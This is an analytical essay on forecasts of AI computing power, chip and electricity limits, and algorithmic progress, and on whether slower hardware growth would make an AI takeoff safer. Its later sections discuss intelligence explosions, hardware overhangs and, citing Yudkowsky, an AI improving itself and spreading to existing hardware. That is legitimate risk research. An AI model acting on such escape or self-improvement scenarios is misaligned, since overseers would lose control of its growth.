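Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was spending about $6 billion a year on computing in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 total. The companies that own most of the data centres have expanded too. Dean lists their planned spending for 2025 as $100 billion at Amazon, $80 billion at Microsoft, $75 billion at Google and $65 billion at Meta. Microsoft has since planned to spend $190 billion.

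If OpenAI's spending kept tripling, it would pass $1 trillion a year in 2029, nearly 1 percent of world output. Investors with complete faith in AI might still fund it. One economic model, GATE, implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result that Epoch AI calls dubious. Epoch AI expects investors to fund an expansion of perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns before funding the next. Each expansion also takes longer than the last because it is held up by a slower part of the supply chain.

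| What a developer has to do | Investment at which this becomes necessary | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
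| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI estimates from these figures that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting. OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing hardware at the time, and at 2.2-fold growth a year it would have had $1 trillion around 2030. Longer waits would delay this to around 2035. If each tenfold increase added only a single year in total, this 67-fold expansion would be delayed by only about two years, so the 2035 forecast depends heavily on delays accumulating from one expansion to the next.

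Delays in building data centres may add up to less than that. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days rather than the usual one or two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. OpenAI's growth has slowed only slightly so far. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data-centre power grew threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and would grow 2.5-fold a year if it reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

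Analysts expect much slower growth in the market as a whole. S&P Global (2026) forecasts that revenue from infrastructure for training and fine-tuning models will rise from $127 billion in 2025 to $336 billion in 2030, or 21 percent a year. It expects revenue from infrastructure for running finished models to grow 39 percent a year and overtake training and fine-tuning revenue in 2027. If spending on the largest training runs grew at only 21 percent a year, a tenfold increase in computation would take a little over four years if chips kept improving and twelve years if they didn't. The leading companies can outgrow the market by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

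### Chips and electricity

Dean wrote his forecast for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. He based it on chip production rather than spending. He expects the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, because the total area of AI chips produced grows 1.65-fold a year and the computation each unit of area can do grows 1.35-fold. He also expects the leading company's share of the total to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its own computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year.

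Only the factor of 1.35 requires better chips. Dean extrapolated it from Epoch AI's historical trend, and his account of how Nvidia will achieve it looks optimistic. He attributes a 1.7-fold gain to the move from TSMC's N4 process, a version of N5, to N3, but even the density of logic circuits rose by less than that between N5 and N3E. His conclusion mostly holds anyway, because the leading company's computing power would still grow about 2.5-fold a year if chips did not improve.

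In Dean's forecast, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are the tightest limits on the number of chips. Producers expanded their capacity for both about 2.5-fold in 2024, but TSMC planned to expand packaging only 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, expected demand to grow at the same rate. Dean thought producers would beat these plans and double capacity each year, but that harder manufacturing would reduce the gain to about 1.65-fold. All these figures are far above the 15 percent a year that Bayesian Investor expected in 2017.

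After 2027 the supply of wafers limits growth. AI chips took up at most 3 percent of TSMC's most advanced production in 2023, so their designers could double their orders every year by taking capacity from other chips. Epoch AI found that AI chips took up 12 percent of advanced logic production in 2025, which is what two doublings from 3 percent would give. Dean expects a share of up to 40 percent by 2027. From then on, chip output could grow only about 1.25-fold a year, because further growth would require new factories. If chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, total computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Better chips would then supply more than half of the doublings in computing power, compared with a little over a third now.

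Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, draws on unpublished revisions by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. It identifies EUV lithography as the main limit and projects that yearly growth in AI computing will fall from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031. World capacity would still rise from about 30 to 370 gigawatts. The forecast assumes that chip makers will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031. If half of the machines' work went into AI chips, chip makers could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts' worth from 2026 on, which leaves little margin for other problems.

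It is unclear whether anyone could power all those chips. Running 370 gigawatts all year takes about 3,200 terawatt-hours, or 12 percent of the electricity the world used in 2024. According to Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030*, the International Energy Agency projected that all data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. The two forecasts differ about threefold, and the one-year gap between their end dates explains little of that difference.

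Researchers at two Washington think tanks see electricity as the main obstacle in the United States. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* concludes that capital markets could finance even its fastest scenario, which would cost $2.35 trillion by 2030, and that chip makers could probably supply the chips. But the new data centres would add 83.7 gigawatts of demand to the American grid, roughly equal to Texas's demand. IFP warns that AI data centres could need over 130 gigawatts more worldwide by 2030, while forecasters expect American generation to grow by only 30 gigawatts.

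Single training runs are also growing quickly. Their power demand has more than doubled each year, and the largest in 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, whereas Colossus needed about 0.3 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* weighs these constraints together. It concludes that developers will probably be able to carry out training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, with power as the first limit and chip production as the next. At fivefold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023, developers would reach that level around the end of 2028. Growth therefore has to slow before 2030 unless the industry does better than Epoch AI thought likely.

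An electricity shortage also makes chip technology more important. A data centre's computing speed is its electrical power multiplied by the number of operations its chips perform per joule. A developer that can't get more power can increase its computation only as fast as chips become more energy-efficient. Their efficiency has recently doubled every 2 to 2.7 years.

### Specialized chips and what they leave behind

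AI chips have improved faster than ordinary processors largely because designers built them for a narrow kind of work. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) explains why this happened when it did. Nvidia's P100, a graphics processor (GPU), performs 3,584 calculations at once, compared with 28 for an Intel processor of the time, though at about a third of the clock speed. In a list compiled by Nvidia, GPUs ran suitable programs between 5 and more than 35 times as fast as ordinary processors. The largest gain was in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

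Developing a specialized chip with the latest manufacturing process cost about $80 million in 2018, so the chip has to keep its advantage over universal processors (those that can run any program) long enough to recoup that money. According to Thompson and Spanuth, universal processors gained 48 percent a year in performance per dollar from 2000 to 2004, but less than 10 percent a year after 2008. If a specialized chip starts with 35 times the performance per dollar and never improves, universal processors would catch up in nine years at 48 percent a year, but would need 37 years at 10 percent. If it starts with five times the performance per dollar, they would need four years at the faster rate and 17 at the slower one.

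The slowdown of Moore's law helped to make specialized AI chips worth developing. Some of the recent growth in price-performance is a response to that slowdown, so the growth does not prove that Moore's law has kept its earlier pace.

Thompson and Spanuth worry about users who still depend on universal processors. For decades, better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. When the most demanding buyers leave for specialized chips, less money remains to improve universal ones, which encourages more buyers to leave. Applications that suit specialized hardware end up in a "fast lane" and the rest in a "slow lane". Rising costs have also reduced the number of suppliers. Of 25 companies that made the most advanced chips around 2000, only three still did in 2018.

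Current AI benefits greatly from the buildout of AI chips because it consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. A method that needed many steps that each depend on the last, or data from unpredictable places in memory, would gain much less. Detailed brain emulation may be such a method. Anyone who cites the growth of AI computing power as evidence that a very different kind of AI is coming has to show that this kind of AI could run on these chips.

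Specialized chips can also help less than expected on work that seems to suit them. An article in Communications of the ACM reports that users in fields such as machine learning often leave much of a chip's speed unused when the chip runs only one part of a larger program. The computer scientist Charles Leiserson says in the article that a specialized chip has to be busy most of the time to justify its cost. Large AI developers can easily keep their chips that busy, but many smaller users don't.

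### Whether better algorithms can make up the difference

A developer that can't get more chips can try to find algorithms that need less computation. Estimates of how fast algorithms are improving vary widely. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the best image-recognition network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than Krizhevsky's 2012 network to do equally well. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. An older study by Katja Grace suggested gains of 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year in six fields, most of them outside machine learning. Cotra chose a figure at the low end because nobody could yet optimize directly for transformative AI.

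More recent estimates are about twice as high. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that better training techniques and data make models three times cheaper to develop each year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put the figure at about 3.5 times. According to Astral Codex Ten, the apparent rate can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Prices are an unreliable measure of algorithmic progress because other factors also lower them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, attribute the very fast fall in the price of a given benchmark score to competition and cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

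These algorithmic gains may depend on growing hardware. According to Bayesian Investor, Hanson noticed that algorithms in several fields had improved about as fast as computers, and argued that hardware progress was the most plausible cause. Researchers with faster computers can test more ideas. One improvement to neural networks, for example, was a very simple mathematical function that researchers had theoretical reasons to avoid, and even afterwards they found it hard to explain why it worked better. Bayesian Investor suspected that selection explains part of the pattern, since people rarely study algorithms in fields where algorithms have stopped improving.

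Whitfill and colleagues turn Hanson's idea into a model. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and E the computing power that researchers use for experiments. They assume

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β and λ are positive constants. The yearly percentage growth of A is then proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow at the same rate, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Halving the growth rate of experimental computing also halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

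Suppose that computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grow threefold a year, so a tenfold increase in effective compute takes about one year. Growth in computing power then falls to 1.4-fold a year. If algorithms keep improving at the old rate, a tenfold increase takes 1.6 years. If their progress slows in proportion, also to 1.4-fold a year, it takes 3.4 years. In this example, whether algorithmic progress depends on hardware therefore matters more than whether algorithms currently improve twofold or threefold a year.

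Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to the "time horizon" measured by the research organization METR, which is the length of the software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI system completes 50 percent of the time. They use OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, and assume that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, systems that can do month-long tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems have to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years.

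As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same algorithms throughout each family. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but doesn't test the more controversial half of the model, the claim that algorithmic progress depends on experimental computing.

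The model also assumes that time horizons have grown at a constant rate since 2019, doubling every seven months. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the more recent doubling time at about four months. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo thinks this is most likely because companies began using much more of their computing power in 2024 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. They can't keep increasing that share for long, so he expects growth to slow toward its old rate.

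AI Futures Project finds a smaller effect from hardware. When it revised the AI 2027 forecasts in December 2025, its median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers moved from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032. About one year of that delay came from expecting slower growth in computing power and research staff, and about another from accounting for the computing power that experiments require. Unlike Whitfill and colleagues, the project assumes that researchers, human or artificial, can speed up algorithmic progress directly. It is hard to tell from past data which approach is right. Computing power, research staff and algorithmic efficiency grew together from 2019 to 2025, so nobody has yet seen how fast algorithms improve when researchers stop getting more chips.

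## Whether slower hardware growth would reduce the risk

Slower growth in computing power would probably delay human-level AI. The delay would make AI safer if people used the time well, or if the AI that eventually arrived improved less suddenly. How suddenly it improves depends partly on what caused the delay. Developers will have few spare chips to run the AI on if it was late because chips were scarce, but they may have a great many if it was late because nobody could write the software.

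### Late software and spare hardware

The hardware argument assumes that cheap brain-level processors will soon lead to the right software. Critics usually attack that step, and in 2010 Shulman and Sandberg asked what to expect if the critics are right.

Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, treats an AI's effective intelligence as proportional to its hardware, since more hardware lets it think faster, think better or run as more copies. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and further growth will require new hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving long after it is powerful enough to run a human-level AI. Whoever finds the software will then have far more computing power than one AI needs, known as a computing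 overhang, and can run many copies at once.

Suppose that in 2030 a developer's budget would be just enough to run one such AI if the software existed, and that the same budget buys twice as much computing power every two years. If the software arrives in 2040, the developer can run 32 copies. If it arrives in 2050, the developer can run about 1,000, and if it arrives in 2060, about 33,000.

An early transition is therefore likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one. In a footnote to their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon likewise noted that a software bottleneck may delay AI yet make it more dangerous. Salamon (2011) had argued that by the time somebody designs the software, the hardware may be able to run it far faster than human thought.

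Sandberg suspected that software was the bottleneck. Computers had become about a billion times more powerful since 1970, and 20 times as many people worked in computer science, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps progress in AI depended on rare insights, and 10,000 people working for one year probably can't find what 1,000 people would find in ten years. In that case the breakthrough could come after decades of disappointing results, when few people were still preparing for it. Developers would have little time to make the AI safe, and a strong incentive to skip safety work in order to be first.

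He also found it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition, but this difficulty holds only as long as hardware keeps improving. If computing power per dollar doubled every ten years after 2030, the developer in the example could run four copies in 2050 instead of 1,000. If it stopped improving, the developer could run only one. Slower hardware growth would therefore reduce the danger that Shulman and Sandberg described. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as a precaution but doubted that anyone would want to.

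### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress is probably bad for humanity's long-term future. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on the book, lists his reasons. Faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they are building. It also enlarges the hardware overhang, which makes a fast takeoff more likely, gives people less opportunity to respond and makes it harder to limit how much hardware an AI can access. Cheap hardware also lets small projects compete, and Bostrom expected them to care less about safety. He saw one advantage in a fast takeoff, a higher chance of a "singleton" (a single decision-maker with no rivals).

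Some of these reasons look stronger now than they did in 2014. Developers succeeded by something close to brute force, and they understand the results poorly. But they succeeded mainly by spending more, so slower hardware growth alone would not have prevented this outcome. High prices have also kept small projects out of the largest training runs, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on comparing two kinds of danger. State risks accumulate for as long as humanity stays in its present situation, while step risks come with a single transition, such as building a superintelligence. Bostrom judged the state risks to be low, so waiting adds little danger. *Superintelligence 27* reports that Kenzi Amodei doubts this. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilization spreading through space, so some step between a star's formation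 and such a civilization must be extremely hard. This step is known as the Great Filter. If it lies ahead of us, something will probably stop us too. A superintelligence that spread through space would be as visible as any other civilization, so it is a poor candidate for the filter, and other dangers deserve more weight.

Whether a delay reduces the total risk depends on how large the other dangers are. Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If all other catastrophes together have a 0.1 percent chance each year, waiting 20 years adds about 2 percent, so the delay helps if it reduces the AI risk below about 8 percent. If they have a 1 percent chance each year, waiting adds about 18 percent, and the delay would increase the total risk even if it made AI perfectly safe. The Great Filter does not establish that the other risks are that high. The step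 that stops most planets from producing spacefaring civilizations may lie in our past, such as the origin of life, or it may be AI itself, which could destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet.

Amodei also questions Bostrom's view that existing hardware is already good enough for most beneficial uses, such as helping people communicate and deliberate. People in the 1960s could have thought the same, and they would have failed to foresee the internet. Safety research has since become another example, because many researchers study how large models go wrong by running experiments on them, which takes a lot of computing power.

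Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may reject Bostrom's conclusion for a different reason. Most of those people will die within a century, and advanced AI might save some of them, so any delay means more of them will die before it could help.

### How much hardware stands idle

Chess provides a small test of the overhang argument. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares Deep Blue with the later program Deep Rybka 3. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and used 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second, while Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202 and used 2.4 billion. The ratings come from different sets of opponents, and Deep Blue's special chips make its speed hard to measure. But the gap is about 500 points, and a player rated that much lower should score only about 5 percent against the stronger one. The hardware of 1997 could evidently have supported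 much better chess than anyone then knew how to program.

Chess had an overhang, but ratings rose in nearly a straight line because programmers found the software improvements one at a time. An overhang leads to a sudden takeoff only if most of the missing improvements are found at once.

Neural networks are a more relevant case. Krizhevsky's 2012 network needed only two graphics cards, a tiny fraction of the world's supply. Training GPT-3 eight years later took several hundred thousand times as much computation, a far larger increase than Moore's law alone would have provided. Developers were using up an overhang of existing hardware, which took years because they had to raise money and build data centres. The supply of idle hardware suitable for AI is now much smaller. By 2025, the leading designers of AI chips were buying over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

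This looks like Sandberg's hardware-limited case, in which an early AI needs so much of the available hardware that few extra copies can run. But Sandberg assumes that running the AI is what takes the most computation. For current AI systems, training takes far more computation than running one copy, so a developer that has just trained a model owns enough chips to run a great many copies.

Take the $1 billion cluster in Dean's forecast, whose 25,000 H100 chips complete 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a 100-day training run. Suppose, for illustration, that the resulting model uses 500 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). At two operations per parameter, each token costs 10¹² operations, so a copy that writes 50 tokens per second needs 5 × 10¹³ operations per second. The cluster sustained 10¹⁹ operations per second during training. It can therefore run

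10¹⁹ ÷ (5 × 10¹³) = 200,000 copies

at once. Chips usually achieve a smaller share of their top speed when they generate text, because they spend more time waiting for memory. At 10 percent utilization instead of 40, the number falls to 50,000.

Each of these copies writes more than ten times as fast as a person talks, but that does not make it equal to a human researcher. If replacing one researcher took 100 copies that tried different approaches and checked one another's work, the cluster would replace 500 to 2,000 researchers as soon as training ended, which is the size of a large AI company's research staff.

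Slower progress in chips would hardly change the number of copies a developer could run after training. If chips were half as fast, the developer would need twice as many to finish the same training run in 100 days, and those chips could still run 200,000 copies. The number would halve only if the developer kept the original number of chips and let the run take 200 days. Less efficient chips therefore delay when a developer can afford the training run more than they reduce the number of copies it can run afterwards.

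Slower hardware growth would limit how many copies of an AI system its developer could run in the years after training it. If the developer's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year, as Dean projects for the leading company, it could run about 2.3 million copies after two years. At 1.4-fold a year, it could run only about 390,000. If the largest available clusters are barely enough for training, slower hardware growth means a slower takeoff, unless better software makes up the difference.

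Yudkowsky thinks slower hardware growth might reduce the risk. An AI that needs an enormous amount of hardware probably has inefficient algorithms, so it has more to gain from improving them. If 99 percent of its computation is unnecessary, removing the waste allows 100 times as many copies to run on the same chips. He therefore doubts that developers could gain time to react by building a slow AI on a very large computer.

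### Engineers that run on the chips they design

Of Sotala and Yampolskiy's three routes to a hard takeoff, the speed explosion should suffer most if chips become harder to improve.

Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil in 2001 why his graph of computing power followed the same trend even after a $1,000 computer had become as powerful as a billion human brains. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should produce a faster trend. Engineers who ran on their own chips would then set off a speed explosion. He does not take the exact arithmetic literally, but he thinks it would be odd to expect minds running a million times as fast as ours to take as long as we do to develop their next chip.

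The usual reply is that factories and experiments would limit the speed of progress. Yudkowsky suggests testing this by checking whether equipment sits idle while researchers sleep. Most laboratories close at night, which implies that equipment isn't their bottleneck. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, so thinking twice as fast would help them little. By this test, chip design depends mainly on thinking and chip manufacturing on equipment, since chip factories run day and night and take four to five years to build.

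Fast thinkers would invest in removing whatever held them back, including by building faster machinery. But building machinery takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm. By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer thought that Moore's law would "play much of a role in the intelligence explosion". He expected an AI to improve its algorithms and spread to existing hardware before it waited for new factories, so slower progress in chips would reassure him very little.

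He also described how an AI might do without factories. If it could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular machines might soon follow. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the structures of most single proteins in 2020, but no such machines have followed. This suggests that the step from prediction to construction is larger than he implied, though it doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold was a specialized program rather than a superintelligence.

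### Better software on the same chips

A software intelligence explosion would need no new hardware. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson describe AI systems that improve neural network designs, training methods and data, and so make themselves more capable on existing chips. Limits on chip manufacturing could not directly slow this process.

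Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many AI researchers can run on those chips. Whether software progress then accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

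*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The table assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and that the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

| r | Change in the time each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
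|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 percent longer | 25 months |
| 1 | None | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 6.3 months |
| 1.9 | 28 percent shorter | 3.4 months |

Even r = 0.8 gives a thousandfold gain in about two years, so the initial speed of progress can matter as much as whether progress accelerates. But these estimates of r come from years in which researchers also got many more chips. If the additional chips caused some of the progress, r will be lower when the number of chips stays fixed.

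#### Whether experiments need more chips

Researchers usually have to test an idea on a computer to find out whether it works. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, and he states it with a formula from economics:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The parameter ρ measures how well labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the term L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labour increases, and Y cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ).

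| ρ | Maximum pace of progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | About 1,000 times |
| 0 | No maximum |

Davidson quotes a post in which Epoch AI uses an estimate from American manufacturing, corresponding to a ρ of about −0.4, and concludes that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson was told that estimates from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, so most imply a low maximum.

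He doubts that economists' estimates of ρ apply to AI research. Economists typically estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their data also cover additional workers rather than smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If a guess from such a small sample is right, replacing the staff with copies of the best researcher would reach the maximum speed-up possible with ρ = −0.4, and that maximum seems too low for superhuman researchers.

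Davidson's best argument is that researchers need experiments rather than chips themselves. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of them. Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that a shortage of large experiments does not strictly limit algorithmic progress, but weaker evidence against a mild limit, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same years and may have hidden the effect.

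He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, computing power would hardly restrict progress until AI supplied about 100,000 times as much research labour as humans do. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without new hardware. If software improved threefold each year, the same gain would take more than ten years.

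In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces computing power in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion. In a version that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, they are complements, so a shortage might stop one. The data therefore do little to settle the disagreement between Davidson and his critics, which is mainly about whether experiments have to keep growing along with the AI models.

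#### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They estimate that the feedback loops in AI research are "not currently strong enough" for this, though apparently getting stronger.

The calculation assumes that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, since both have recently grown about threefold a year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort again, so each point must increase research effort by roughly 15 percent.

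To estimate how much AI contributes, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every eight points, or about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, in which case the gain per point would be smaller.

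The result is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year but also cite an estimate of tenfold for all training methods together. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort still grew threefold, the loop would need only one doubling of research effort about every 9.4 points, and the reported gain would be enough. If AI had only doubled productivity, the loop would fall short on either estimate. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, so it may understate the effect of the newest models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

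This calculation is especially relevant to a hardware slowdown because it holds the supply of chips fixed. If Cunningham and colleagues are right and that supply stopped growing today, AI would keep improving itself for a while, but each round of improvement would be weaker than the last. If the supply keeps growing every year, AI can keep improving rapidly even without a self-sustaining loop.

Better algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

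C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further improvements in algorithms achieve nothing until T grows. On the other hand, researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected to have more chips. If they knew that the supply would stop growing, they might look for different ones.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines how AI takes over research tasks that only humans could do before. It leaves out shortages of computing power for training or experiments, so it cannot show that a software explosion would continue through a chip shortage. Cunningham and Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

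### Delay and preparation

A hardware slowdown gives people more time before human-level AI arrives, but it may not give them more time afterwards. If the software feedback loop is strong enough, the takeoff could still last only months. Extra years help most if AI improves gradually during them, because researchers can then test safety methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. They help less if people conclude during a long plateau that the danger has passed, as in Sandberg's late-breakthrough scenario.

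The table refers to the total computing power available for AI, whether its growth comes from better chips or more of them.

| Growth in computing power | Arrival date | Speed of takeoff | Number of copies | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | Earliest if AI needs more computation; little affected if it needs a rare insight | Fastest, especially if the software comes late | Many on the training cluster, and rapidly more afterwards | Least |
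| Slows | Later if AI needs more computation; perhaps also if insights depend on experiments | Slower, unless better software makes up the difference | About as many on the training cluster, but slower growth afterwards | More before arrival, perhaps no more after it |
| Stops | Much later, or never if better algorithms are not enough | Depends on software alone | Fixed by existing chips, except for gains in efficiency | Most before arrival, but possibly little warning |
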